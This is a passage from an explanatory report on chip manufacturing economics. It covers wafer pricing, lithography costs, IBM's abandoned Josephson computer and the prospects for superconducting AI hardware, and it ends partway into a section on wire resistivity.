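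董 reports in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* that TSMC has since raised the price of some 3 nm wafers by up to 15% for the second half of 2026, because demand exceeded supply. If that increase applied to the $25,000–27,000 wafer, 3 nm and 2 nm wafers would sell for about the same price, and a 2 nm transistor would be 9% to 16% cheaper than a 3 nm one, although the cost of making each would not have changed.

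### The dispute over 28 nm

In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach argued that the price of a transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm node, which TSMC brought into mass production around 2012. Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, which promotes stacking circuits instead of shrinking them, so the claim suits its business. But Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion at an industry conference in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah showed that the cost of 100 million gates (small groups of transistors that perform one logical step) had risen since 28 nm.

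*Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) summarises a talk in which Greg Yeric of the chip designer Arm questioned the evidence that the cost per transistor rose after 28 nm. All the graphs showing a rise came from one consulting firm's model, because foundries publish no price lists. Early data on a new node also tend to overstate its cost, since yields improve with practice. Yeric's own graph showed the cost per transistor falling quickly for a chip that sells 100 million units, but much more slowly for one that sells 300,000, because the cost of design and masks (the templates for printing each layer) is spread over fewer units.

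Intel disagreed outright. In *Moore's Law*, its manufacturing chief, Holt (2016), calculated the cost per transistor as the cost per unit of silicon area multiplied by the area per transistor. Holt reported that the cost per unit of area was rising faster than before, but that Intel had packed transistors closely enough for the cost per transistor to keep falling at its old rate through the 14 nm node. These were Intel's internal costs, which outsiders could not check. Intel's next node, 10 nm, arrived about three years late, so its results up to 14 nm were a poor guide to what came after.

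Part of the disagreement is about the difference between costs and prices. A foundry's largest cost is its equipment, and Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, explains that TSMC writes off equipment over five years and buildings over ten. Once the equipment is written off, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half. TSMC passes on only some of that saving, so it earns a higher margin on old nodes than on new ones. A graph of manufacturing costs at launch can therefore look quite different from a graph of customer prices some years later.

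Jones, who sells a competing cost model, also thought CSET's wafer prices were too low for old nodes and too high for 5 nm. CSET had assumed the same ratio of costs and profit at every node and a depreciation rate that doesn't match TSMC's accounts. If CSET's 5 nm price was only 10% too high and its 7 nm price was correct, the chip would cost about $216 at 5 nm, and the price of a transistor would have fallen 7% between 7 nm and 5 nm instead of rising 2%.

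CSET's table fits a slowdown in price declines after 28 nm better than a complete stop. The price of the same chip fell by 30% between 16 nm and 7 nm, whereas two steps at the old rate would have halved it. At the newest nodes, the price per transistor appears to be rising. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that making a billion transistors on a large AI chip costs about $5.40 at TSMC's 5 nm node and about $11 at A16, the node after 2 nm. Bajarin had to piece together wafer prices, yields and densities, and is more confident that the cost is rising than of the exact figures. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumoured price of $45,000 for an A16 wafer. That would fit a rise, because the wafer would have to hold 50% more transistors than a $30,000 2 nm wafer to keep the price per transistor the same.

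### What a factory costs

Wafer prices have risen largely because factories have become more expensive. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost roughly $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm and A16. That is a rise of about 80% in the five and a half years between the start of 5 nm and 2 nm production, compared with the 160% implied by Rock's law. Chipmakers reused 60% to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition, but they can reuse less at the newest nodes because the redesigned transistors and power wiring make much of it obsolete.

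A factory of that size makes three million wafers in five years, so $16 billion comes to about $5,300 a wafer and $29 billion to about $9,700. If the factory runs at half capacity, the higher figure rises to $19,300, which would take up most of the price of a 2 nm wafer. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete at the leading edge, and even they have reason to build cautiously. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that chipmakers were reluctant to expand aggressively even though a shortage of TSMC wafers was limiting the production of AI chips. Even so, TSMC expected to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026).

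### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography is the step that prints the circuit. A machine shines light through or off a mask and focuses the pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory develops the coating, etches the pattern into the material underneath, and repeats the process for dozens of layers. The smallest feature that one exposure can print is about

*k* × wavelength ÷ NA

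where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* depends on the process and is seldom much below 0.3. The older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and can print features of about 40 nm. To go smaller, factories divide a layer into two or more coarser patterns and print them in turn. Each extra pass needs its own etching and often its own mask, and a small misalignment between passes can ruin chips.

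Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by turning about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into plasma. Each mirror loses roughly 30% of the light, which leaves about 2% after eleven reflections. For years, too little light reached the wafer for the machine to work at a profitable speed.

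Japanese researchers printed the first EUV patterns in the mid-1980s. ASML, the Dutch company that is still the only maker of EUV machines, delivered prototypes in 2006. In 2012 its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to buy 23% of the company and to put about €1.4 billion into its research. As late as January 2016, McLellan wrote only that it would be nice if EUV arrived in time for 5 nm. Volume production with EUV began around 2019.

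An EUV machine cost $120 million in 2020, and a 5 nm wafer needed up to fourteen EUV layers, according to TechSpot's account of the CSET report. If a machine exposes 100 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time and lasts five years, it makes 3.5 million exposures at about $34 each, so fourteen layers add about $480 to a wafer that sells for $17,000. Printing many of those layers on older machines would have taken three or four passes per layer, tied up more equipment and spoiled more chips. A laboratory that needed only 10,000 exposures would have paid $12,000 for each. TSMC, which owned 56% of the world's installed EUV machines in 2023, had enough volume to justify the price.

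### The 450 mm wafer

Intel, Samsung and TSMC also wanted larger wafers. In 2008 they announced a move from 300 mm to 450 mm, to begin around 2012. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, and many steps, such as etching or cleaning, treat the whole wafer at once. Lithography gains much less because the machine exposes the wafer one small field at a time. If lithography were a quarter of the processing cost and every other step cost 1.4 times as much per wafer, each chip would cost

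0.25 + 0.75 × 1.4 ÷ 2.25 = 0.72

times as much as before. These shares are only illustrative, but a saving of that order would have been worth having.

The equipment makers had little reason to provide it. They would have had to redesign nearly every machine in the factory for about three customers, who would then have bought fewer machines because each one would process more silicon. ASML suspended its 450 mm work in 2013, and the chipmakers' joint research programme in New York State had closed by 2017. Larger wafers would have made existing chips cheaper, but this would mostly have benefited the chipmakers, who could keep using the existing wafer size. EUV, by contrast, replaced a method that was reaching its limits, so ASML could charge a high price for it.

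### High-NA machines

ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* reports that this lets one exposure print features of 8 nm instead of 13 nm. Each machine costs about $400 million, roughly twice as much as an ordinary (Low-NA) EUV machine. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) reports that ten High-NA machines were running at four customers by September 2026, with three more on the way.

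| Company | Planned or actual use in production | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Some layers of PC processors | 2026 |
| Samsung | DRAM memory | 2028 |
| SK hynix | DRAM memory | 2028 |
| TSMC | Advanced processors | 2030 |

TSMC has been the main holdout. In 2025 it decided not to use High-NA for A14, a node due in 2028, because it could keep the number of processing steps about the same without High-NA (van Gerven (2025), in *TSMC skips high-NA for A14*). In 2026 it extended the delay through 2029. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June that TSMC had bought High-NA machines for research and that cost was the only reason for not using them in production.

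Hutcheson (2026) rejects this explanation in *The New Intel Trinity*. Printing a layer in two passes takes two Low-NA machines, which together cost as much as one High-NA machine and spoil more chips. DRAM makers watch costs more closely than anyone, and they are adopting High-NA. Hutcheson thinks the real obstacle is the size of the exposure. High-NA optics cover only half the usual field, so a large AI chip needs two exposures joined precisely at the edge, a process called stitching. DRAM chips are small enough not to need stitching.

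The small field also slows the machine down. *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026) reports that ASML expects High-NA machines to be up to 40% more productive with 12-inch masks than with today's 6-inch ones. Under the same assumptions as before, an exposure on a $200 million Low-NA machine costs about $57 in machine time. If a High-NA machine with 12-inch masks were as fast as the Low-NA machine, an exposure would cost $114, or about $160 with 6-inch masks.

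For a layer that needs two Low-NA passes, High-NA therefore costs $46 more in machine time but saves a second round of coating and etching. It may also improve yield, and on a $30,000 wafer a 0.15% improvement would cover the $46. For a layer that needs only one Low-NA pass, High-NA costs nearly three times as much and saves nothing. TSMC's position makes sense if its engineers can still print most layers in one Low-NA pass.

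Later events fit Wei's account better than Hutcheson's. Hutcheson expected the larger masks in 2029 and thought TSMC was waiting for them. But TSMC and ASML (2026) announced in September that TSMC would start using High-NA in 2030 and begin production with 12-inch masks only in 2033. TSMC is evidently willing to start with the small field once enough layers need the finer printing.

Intel's early use of High-NA does not settle the question of cost. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) describes the layers as qualified on both kinds of machine, so Intel could print them without High-NA. ASML's plans suggest that the older Low-NA machines will dominate for years. It aimed to deliver at least 60 of them in 2026 and about 80 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026), and it sold two High-NA machines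 in the first quarter of 2026. ASML also reportedly plans to charge more for Low-NA machines (Shilov, *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*, 2026), which would make High-NA look cheaper by comparison.

### Why buyers pay for a newer node

Khan and Mann argued in 2020 that old nodes were uneconomic because larger transistors use more power. They calculated that running AI on older AI chips would cost at least ten times as much overall as on the latest ones. Antoine Buteau's *Compute is not a commodity* cites an estimate that the newest AI chips are 33 times as cost-effective as those made on older nodes.

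Very old chips still fit this pattern. By Epoch AI's figures, about 200 of NVIDIA's P100 cards from 2016 match the peak performance of one GB300. Running at full load for a year, the P100s would use about $44,000 of electricity at 300 watts each, while the GB300 would use about $1,000 at 1,400 watts. Much of that difference comes from better chip design, which has kept raising computation per dollar while the price of a transistor has stalled.

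Saving energy is a weaker reason to move up a single node. A 5 nm chip uses 30% less power than a 7 nm chip at the same speed, or runs 15% faster at the same power. In the worked example for the H100, which TSMC makes on a process from its 5 nm family, electricity costs 8.7 cents out of $1.33 an hour. Without the 30% saving it would cost 12.4 cents, adding under 3% to the total. The 15% speed gain is worth more, since it cuts the cost of each operation by 13%. Where a site has no spare power, the 30% saving lets it run 43% more chips.

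Density matters most for large AI chips. Lithography machines can print a chip of at most about 858 square millimetres, and the H100 takes up 814. By CSET's figures, a 7 nm chip of the same size would hold only 56% as many transistors. It would save the buyer about $108 in silicon (1/71 of the difference between the two wafer prices), out of roughly $52,400 for the card with its share of the server and network. If speed fell in proportion to the number of transistors, each operation would cost nearly 80% more. The real penalty would be smaller, because designers can join two chips in one package, as NVIDIA does with Blackwell, and because memory often limits speed, but it would still be far more than the $108 saved.

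Bajarin finds that AI companies judge a chip by its output per watt and per dollar spent on the whole installation, and hardly negotiate over the price of a transistor. Makers of cheap phones are less able to absorb higher prices. If a wafer holds 600 working phone processors and its price rises from $17,000 to $30,000, the cost of each processor rises from $28 to $50, which is a lot for a phone that sells for $200.

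Even for AI chips, the gain from a new node is getting smaller. TSMC's A13, due in 2029, reduces chip area by only about 6% compared with A14, although customers can reuse their A14 designs with little extra work. Memory cells on the processor have hardly shrunk since 5 nm, according to Or-Bach, so a chip that devotes much of its area to them gets less than the advertised density improvement.

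## Superconducting computers, from IBM's project to designs for AI

A superconducting computer replaces transistors with switches made of materials that carry current without resistance when very cold. These switches are faster than transistors and use far less energy, but they work only at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C), so the computer needs a powerful refrigerator. IBM worked on such a machine for almost twenty years and gave up in 1983, largely because silicon chips had improved more than expected.

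Interest in superconducting computers has returned because many AI data centres are short of electricity. On paper, a design from the Belgian research centre imec would do roughly 20 to 60 times as much calculation per watt as recent AI chips, even after counting the power used for cooling. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computation, so the purchase price matters more to most buyers. Nobody has published a price for such a machine.

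### How a Josephson junction switches

In an ordinary chip, much of the power goes into moving information along wires. A superconducting wire has no resistance, so a signal can cross it with almost no loss.

The switch is called a Josephson junction, after Brian Josephson, who worked out its behaviour as a graduate student at Cambridge in the early 1960s. It has two superconducting layers with a very thin barrier between them. While the current stays below a critical value, pairs of electrons tunnel through the barrier without producing a voltage. When the current exceeds that value, the junction produces a short voltage pulse.

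Quantum mechanics fixes the size of the pulse. Its voltage multiplied by its duration equals the magnetic flux quantum, which is about 2 millivolts times one picosecond (a trillionth of a second). For a critical current of 10 microamperes, the energy released is roughly

critical current × flux quantum = 10⁻⁵ amperes × 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds = 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules

which is the figure that imec gives, with a switching time of about a picosecond. To store a bit, engineers use a superconducting ring. A current can circulate in the ring indefinitely, and the magnetic flux it encloses comes in whole quanta, so one quantum can stand for a 1 and none for a 0. Junctions in the ring let a quantum in or out.

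At its peak rate, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit floating-point operation, enough to switch a superconducting junction 35 million times. A superconducting computer's energy advantage is far smaller than that, because each operation requires switching junctions thousands of times and the refrigerator also uses power.

The circuits have to stay near 4 kelvin. Niobium, the usual material, stops superconducting above about 9 kelvin, and the newer compound in imec's wires stops at 14 kelvin. Designers leave a wide margin below these limits because a junction's critical current shrinks as its temperature approaches them. Liquid helium boils at 4.2 kelvin, which makes it a convenient coolant.

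The other reason is thermal noise. At 4.2 kelvin, random thermal energy is about 1/345 of the switching energy. At 77 kelvin, where liquid nitrogen boils, it would be 1/19, and at room temperature about a fifth, so heat alone would often flip the switches. Designers could raise the currents to compensate, but each switch would then use more energy. So even a superconductor that needed no cooling would not be enough to make this kind of logic work at room temperature.

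### IBM's Josephson computer

IBM had already tried superconductors in the 1950s, when it put about 100 people to work on the cryotron, a switch in which the magnetic field of one wire destroys the superconductivity of another. Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012) report in *Superconductivity at IBM* that cryotrons ran up to 100 times slower than expected and that IBM could not make them reliably. The company ended the work in 1965.

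By then an IBM researcher, Juri Matisoo, had begun making Josephson junctions, and in 1966 he reported one that switched in under a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The main history of the programme that followed is Mody's *Between research and development* (2016). The National Security Agency wanted a faster machine for breaking Soviet codes, and from late 1972 it paid about a quarter of the costs. At its peak in the early 1980s, the programme employed around 125 people and cost about $20 million a year. Mody estimates the total cost at about a quarter of a billion 2016 dollars.

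The goal was a complete computer, with its processor and fast memory in one cold container. In 1978 Matisoo told Physics Today that such a machine might execute its simplest instruction in a few nanoseconds. IBM's fastest computer on the market took 58 nanoseconds, so Matisoo hoped for a 10- to 50-fold improvement. Wilhelm Anacker, who ran the programme, expected silicon to improve more slowly because of the heat it gave off.

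The switches were as fast as promised. In the late 1970s, IBM built chains of gates that each passed on a signal in as little as 13 picoseconds. Gallagher and colleagues compare this speed with that of silicon at the 90 nm node, which arrived only in the early 2000s. The gates were about 25 years ahead of silicon, but IBM could not build a computer with a similar lead.

One obstacle was a fault called punch-through. IBM's junctions latched: once switched on, they stayed on until the power supply fell to zero and reversed at the end of each cycle. If the supply reversed too quickly, a gate sometimes failed to reset. Slower reversals made the fault exponentially rarer but did not eliminate it, although physicists had first thought there was a speed below which it never happened. With several hundred thousand gates, even very rare failures matter. Gallagher and colleagues estimate that a cycle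 of 2 nanoseconds might have been acceptable in a large system, and that 1 nanosecond probably would not have been. The machine's cycle was therefore more than a hundred times as long as the delay of its fastest gates.

Memory was even harder. The programme aimed for a chip that stored 4,000 bits and could deliver any of them in a nanosecond. The chip needed many kinds of device, precisely timed relative to one another, and by 1983 IBM's reviewers doubted that the memory cells could shrink much further. Thermal noise also limited how far the logic could shrink, because it meant the critical current of IBM's junctions could not practically go below about 100 microamperes.

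The early junctions also contained lead alloys, which deteriorated as the chips went back and forth between room temperature and 4 kelvin. IBM moved to niobium in the early 1980s and set up a development line at its factory in East Fishkill, New York. By mid-1983 the line had met most of its targets, with critical currents varying by 10–15% across a chip. IBM never built the small prototype computer it had planned, although a three-chip model of the computer's critical signal path did run.

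Meanwhile, silicon kept improving. In 1980 Emerson Pugh, a physicist and manager at IBM, led a committee that tried to predict both technologies 15 years ahead. It estimated that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. One IBM physicist thought the advantage was threefold at most, which was too little to justify the programme as it stood. Matisoo's estimate of 10 to 50 times compared the new machine with the computer on sale in 1978, whereas Pugh's committee compared it with the silicon it would have to compete against.

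Later that year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the programme. Joseph Logue, an engineer who had voted to continue, blamed poor management and took over for two years. Pugh's second study, in 1983, was less favourable than the first. Preventing punch-through would slow the chips, and even the most optimistic estimates of their lead over silicon had fallen. IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983.

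Mody found that the programme's veterans agree it was right to stop but disagree about why. Some blame memory, others punch-through, and others the progress of silicon. These reasons are connected, since IBM could have tolerated a slower clock and a small memory if it had still expected a 50-fold lead over silicon. Logue's explanation is less convincing, because the Japanese government ran its own Josephson programme from 1981 to 1989, under different managers, and also concluded that silicon had moved too fast to catch.

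### The Cray-3 and a second attempt at superconductors

Silicon also overtook a fast machine built from another semiconductor. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, built the Cray-3 out of gallium arsenide, which is faster than silicon but much harder to work with. He intended it to be ten times as fast as the Cray-2 (Computer History Museum's *Smaller and Faster*). By the time the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory cancelled its order in 1991, the project had cost more than $200 million (Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*). An American atmospheric research centre ran one of the machines and found that its square-root circuit gave a wrong answer for about one input in 65,000 (NCAR's *CCC Cray-3*). Other designers were already getting their speed by combining many slower processors, an approach Cray rejected. The company had sold one partly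 completed machine when it went bankrupt in March 1995, with debts of $18.8 million and 300 employees to lay off (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

The American government funded superconducting computers again in the 2010s. Ambature's *Efficient Computing*, a memo from a company that promotes its own superconducting materials, describes a 2013 estimate by Holmes, Ripple and Manheimer that a superconducting machine could perform a billion billion operations a second (one exaFLOP/s) on about 2 megawatts, or 500 billion FLOP/s per watt. The intelligence research agency IARPA then paid IBM, Raytheon-BBN and Northrop Grumman to work towards a small model of such a computer. The title of HPCwire's *How the US Could Achieve Superconducting Supercomputing in Five Years* (2014) shows the optimism of the time.

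The most efficient silicon supercomputer of 2014 reached 5.27 billion FLOP/s per watt, so the superconducting design's projected efficiency was about 95 times as high. By June 2023 the American supercomputer Frontier had reached 52.59 billion FLOP/s per watt, which reduced the projected advantage to less than 10 times, and no superconducting supercomputer had appeared. The most advanced superconducting processors described in *Superconducting Digital Computing* (Herr and Herr, 2021) handled only 8 or 16 bits at a time.

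### The power needed for cooling

A refrigerator moves heat from a cold place to a warm one, and thermodynamics sets a minimum on the work this takes. An amount of heat *Q* leaving the chip at temperature *T*_cold carries entropy *Q*/*T*_cold. The room has to receive at least as much entropy, so the refrigerator must release at least *Q* × *T*_room/*T*_cold of heat into it. The difference between the heat released and the heat removed is the work *W*:

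*W*/*Q* ≥ (*T*_room − *T*_cold) ÷ *T*_cold = (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74

Even a perfect refrigerator therefore needs 74 watts to remove one watt of heat at 4 kelvin. Real refrigerators need several times more. imec's design allows 500 watts for each watt removed, which corresponds to about 15% of the ideal efficiency.

Ambature gives a simple formula for the break-even point. If the cold machine's cooling takes *C* watts per watt and the ordinary machine's takes *N*, the cold circuits must use less power than the ordinary ones by a factor of

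(1 + *C*) ÷ (1 + *N*)

The factor is about 440 if *C* is 500 and *N* is 0.14, the allowance for cooling and power losses in the worked example for the H100.

The overhead depends heavily on the size of the refrigerator. Herr and Herr, who worked at imec in 2021, presented the estimates below. The last column compares a superconducting machine with NVIDIA's AI systems of the time.

| Size of machine (petaFLOP/s) | Watts of cooling per watt removed | Share of ideal efficiency | Gain in power efficiency |
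|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,500 | 1% | 7 times |
| 100 | 1,750 | 4% | 23 times |
| 500 | 450 | 16% | 90 times |
| 5,000 | 325 | 23% | 124 times |
| 100,000 | 250 | 30% | 160 times |

In every row, the cooling overhead times the gain is about 40,000. The estimates therefore assume that the cold circuits are about 40,000 times as efficient as NVIDIA's at any size, and that only the refrigeration improves with scale.

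Large refrigerators do better partly because some of the heat they remove doesn't come from computing. Cables and supports conduct heat in from the room, which Joshi (2025), in *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, identifies as a limit on the power available for cold computation. At the efficiency imec expects, a machine of 10 petaFLOP/s would release only half a watt at 4 kelvin, so even a small leak could double the load. A machine two thousand times as large would release a kilowatt, and the same leak would add very little to that.

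In 2024 imec was more cautious, finding that the superconducting system becomes the more efficient one only at tens to hundreds of petaFLOP/s, equivalent to a few dozen to a few hundred H100s. That threshold rules out phones and ordinary office servers but is no obstacle for AI developers, whose clusters are far larger.

### Testing the claim of a hundredfold gain

The machine in imec's design is a stack of about 100 circuit boards the size of a shoebox, with a cooler that fills three server racks. It would perform 20 exaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, release 1 kilowatt at 4 kelvin and draw 500 kilowatts at the wall. That comes to

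20 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 500,000 = 40 trillion FLOP/s per watt

imec's initial calculations promised a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency over the best silicon. It also gives the machine's efficiency as more than 100 trillion operations per second per watt, but that is true only with 8-bit numbers and sparsity (skipping zeros).

The table compares the design with three NVIDIA chips at 16-bit precision, without sparsity. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s and 400 watts, and the GB300 at about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s and 1,400 watts. The last two columns double each chip's power to cover the rest of the server, the network and cooling, as in the worked example.

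| Chip | Trillion FLOP/s per watt, chip alone | imec's advantage | Trillion FLOP/s per watt, whole installation | imec's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.78 | 51 times | 0.39 | 102 times |
| H100 (2022) | 1.41 | 28 times | 0.71 | 56 times |
| GB300 (2025) | 1.79 | 22 times | 0.90 | 45 times |

A hundredfold gain was a fair estimate against a complete A100 system, but against a GB300 system the gain is less than half that. If silicon's performance per watt keeps growing by 18% a year, as it did from the A100 to the GB300, the gain will shrink to about ninefold in ten years.

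The 500 kilowatts also appear to cover only refrigeration. A superconducting computer still needs storage, power supplies and data links at room temperature, and in the 2013 estimate these took 1.6 of the 1.9 megawatts. Ambature thinks modern equipment would need only 213 to 640 kilowatts. Adding that to the power used by imec's machine would reduce its advantage over a GB300 system from 45 times to between 20 and 31 times.

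Anna Herr and Quentin Herr have since helped found Snowcap Compute, an American start-up. The company expects about 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips of 2025, including the power used for cooling, according to Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). This is more believable than a hundredfold gain because it is close to the chip-alone figures in the table.

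Some press accounts have exaggerated the gain by misunderstanding the cooling. Flaherty's *Snowcap raises $23m for super cooled computing* suggests that a 1,200-watt GPU could become a 48-watt one, with a cooling system that uses about 100 watts for the rack. But even a perfect refrigerator using 100 watts could remove only 1.5 watts of heat at 4.5 kelvin. If Snowcap's figure already includes cooling, the 48 watts must cover both the chip and its cooling, and the chip itself could give off only about a tenth of a watt.

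### The liquid-nitrogen alternative

Cooling to 77 kelvin takes far less energy than cooling to 4 kelvin. An ideal refrigerator would use about 3 watts of power for each watt of heat it removed at 77 kelvin, and liquid nitrogen is cheap and plentiful. The usual superconducting circuits don't work at that temperature, but ordinary CMOS chips do, and they run more efficiently. The ETA-10 supercomputer used liquid nitrogen cooling in the 1980s.

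Joshi, a programme manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, calculated the cost of running a nitrogen-cooled machine that used 45 times less power than a conventional one. The machine would boil off purchased nitrogen, which costs 25 cents a kilogram and absorbs 200,000 joules per kilogram.

| | Conventional | Cooled with nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the computers | 5,000 kW | 111 kW |
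| Electricity per year, at 10 cents per kWh | $4.4 million | $0.1 million |
| Nitrogen per year | None | 17.5 million kg |
| Cost of nitrogen per year | None | $4.4 million |

At these prices, the nitrogen costs as much as the electricity it saves. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat takes $4.50 of nitrogen, 45 times the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, so a 45-fold saving in power only breaks even. Joshi leaves out heat leaking in from the room, which would raise the cost of nitrogen further.

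The owner could instead recycle the nitrogen or cool the machine directly with refrigerators. The best 77-kelvin cooler in Ambature's comparison draws 10.7 watts for each watt of heat it removes. With 111 of these coolers, each removing a kilowatt, the whole installation would draw about 1.3 megawatts and use $1.1 million of electricity a year. It would save about $3.2 million a year, not counting the price of the coolers.

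That still depends on the 45-fold gain. Joshi reports a gain of more than tenfold for cooled CMOS chips. At exactly tenfold, the computers would use 500 kilowatts and the coolers 5,350, which is more than the conventional machine needed. The chips have to become about 12 times as efficient before cooling them saves any power.

### Junction density and memory

Josephson junctions are much larger than modern transistors. The niobium process that Herr and Herr described in 2021 had features of 0.25 micrometres, similar to silicon in the late 1990s, and could make chips with about a million junctions. They aim for 400 million junctions per square centimetre. An H100 has about 9.8 billion transistors per square centimetre, roughly 25 times that target.

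A faster clock makes up for some of this. imec is aiming for 30 to 50 billion cycles per second, compared with one to two billion for a GPU, and it expects clock speed multiplied by device density to be comparable to that of 7 nm silicon. The planned computing rate is much harder to explain. The A100, a 7 nm chip, delivers about 0.04 petaFLOP/s per square centimetre. Herr and Herr's design would deliver 3.15 petaFLOP/s from a unit 13 millimetres across, nearly fifty times as much per unit area. Part of the increase comes from stacking several chips in each unit, which is possible because they give off so little heat. The rest would have to come from using a much larger share of the devices for arithmetic, and nobody has shown that in hardware.

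Memory is as difficult now as it was for IBM. Herr and Herr estimate that on-chip superconducting memory holds about 5 megabytes per square centimetre, compared with 500 for silicon. At that density, the 50-megabyte cache of a single H100 would take up 10 square centimetres.

To store larger amounts of data, imec plans to use stacks of chilled DRAM. Reading a bit from ordinary high-bandwidth memory takes roughly 4 picojoules. If the memory released that heat at 4 kelvin, the machine's entire 1-kilowatt cooling budget would allow reads of only about 31 trillion bytes per second. That is the memory bandwidth of about nine H100s, for a machine that does as much arithmetic as 20,000 of them. The designers therefore have to put the DRAM in a warmer part of the cooler, greatly reduce its energy use, or read from it rarely.

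Herr and Herr accept this limit and recommend the technology for large jobs that reuse each piece of data many times. Training a model or answering many users at once can reuse data this way, but answering one user at a time does not and would leave most of the machine's arithmetic units idle.

Laboratories are still looking for better memory. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting bit that flips with about five times the least energy that physics allows. The claimed advantage over today's chips is a factor of a million, which would fall to about 2,000 with a cooling overhead of 500 watts per watt. That would still be a large gain, but the result is for a single bit, and the difficulty with superconducting memory has been fitting enough bits on a chip.

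### What a buyer could afford to pay

One machine of imec's design would match the peak rate of about 20,000 H100s. At the prices in the worked example, those H100s cost $1.06 billion with their servers and network, and use about $15 million of electricity a year. The superconducting machine would use less than $400,000 of electricity a year, saving about $75 million over five years. If upkeep and utilisation were equal, the buyer would break even at a purchase price of about $1.13 billion, only 7% more than the price of the H100 system.

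This is the main economic objection to superconducting computers, whose best-established advantage is that they use less energy. The owner would also save on the building's power and cooling equipment, but even with those savings, based on Epoch AI's cost shares, the computer would break even at only about 1.4 times the price of the servers it replaced.

The purchase price could be much lower than that. The refrigerator is probably a small part of it, since Herr and Herr show a figure of $2 million beside a commercial cooler of the right size. imec's process is also designed for 193 nm lithography, so it would not need EUV machines. If each small stack of chips did the work of three H100s, the machine could be far cheaper to make than the chips it replaced.

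Development cost would then matter more, because each machine is so powerful that few customers would need one. Suppose, for illustration, that development cost $3 billion and the maker sold ten machines, which together would match 200,000 H100s. Each sale would have to recover $300 million of the development cost. The maker could still profit while charging less than the price of silicon, but only if the machine reached its planned speed and its memory kept up. If it reached only a tenth of that speed, the break-even price would fall to about $110 million, and each machine's share of the development cost alone would be nearly three times that.

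Supporters reply that many buyers can't get more electricity at any reasonable price. Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel who chairs Snowcap's board, told Reuters that a lot of data centres were "just being limited by power availability." A site with enough power for 20,000 H100s at full load, about 28 megawatts, could run 56 of imec's machines. But there are other ways around power shortages. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centres in different regions, so that a large cluster doesn't have to draw all its power from one place.

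Michael Lafferty, Snowcap's chief executive, also expects customers to care more about speed than efficiency. He told Reuters that "performance sells" and that Snowcap was raising performance while lowering power use.

### What existed by December 2026

imec had made several of the parts by June 2024. These included superconducting wires 50 nanometres wide in two connected layers, capacitors, and junctions 210 nanometres across. The full design calls for 16 layers of wiring, along with working logic and memory.

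On 1 December 2026 the American start-up Great Sky announced that imec had invested in it and that the two would develop proof-of-concept chips combining superconducting circuits with CMOS. Great Sky's circuits are analogue and send signals as single particles of light, whereas imec's design is for a digital machine. Great Sky has already sent several chip designs for manufacture and tested its technology on data from fusion experiments. The joint chips did not yet exist at the time of the announcement, and they will be small demonstrations.

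When it launched in June 2025, Snowcap Compute said it had solved the key engineering problems, including scaling and compatibility with existing factories. It planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026, with complete systems to follow. By early December neither Snowcap nor imec appeared to have published a price or measurements from a working AI chip.

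## Better wires, and what a room-temperature superconductor would change

Chipmakers can make an ordinary silicon chip faster by improving the wires between its transistors. The thinnest of these wires are 20 nm wide or less, and copper that thin conducts several times worse than copper in a household cable. Chip factories already use ruthenium and molybdenum in parts of the wiring, and laboratories are testing other conductors. A better conductor speeds up signals but leaves most of the energy they use unchanged. In 2023, South Korean researchers thought they had found a superconductor that worked at room temperature, but even such a material would have the same limit.

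### Why thin copper wires conduct badly

A wire's resistance is its resistivity, a property of the material, multiplied by its length and divided by its cross-sectional area. Bulk copper has a resistivity of 1.68 microhm-centimetres (µΩ·cm). Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance even at the same resistivity, and resistivity also rises in very thin wires.

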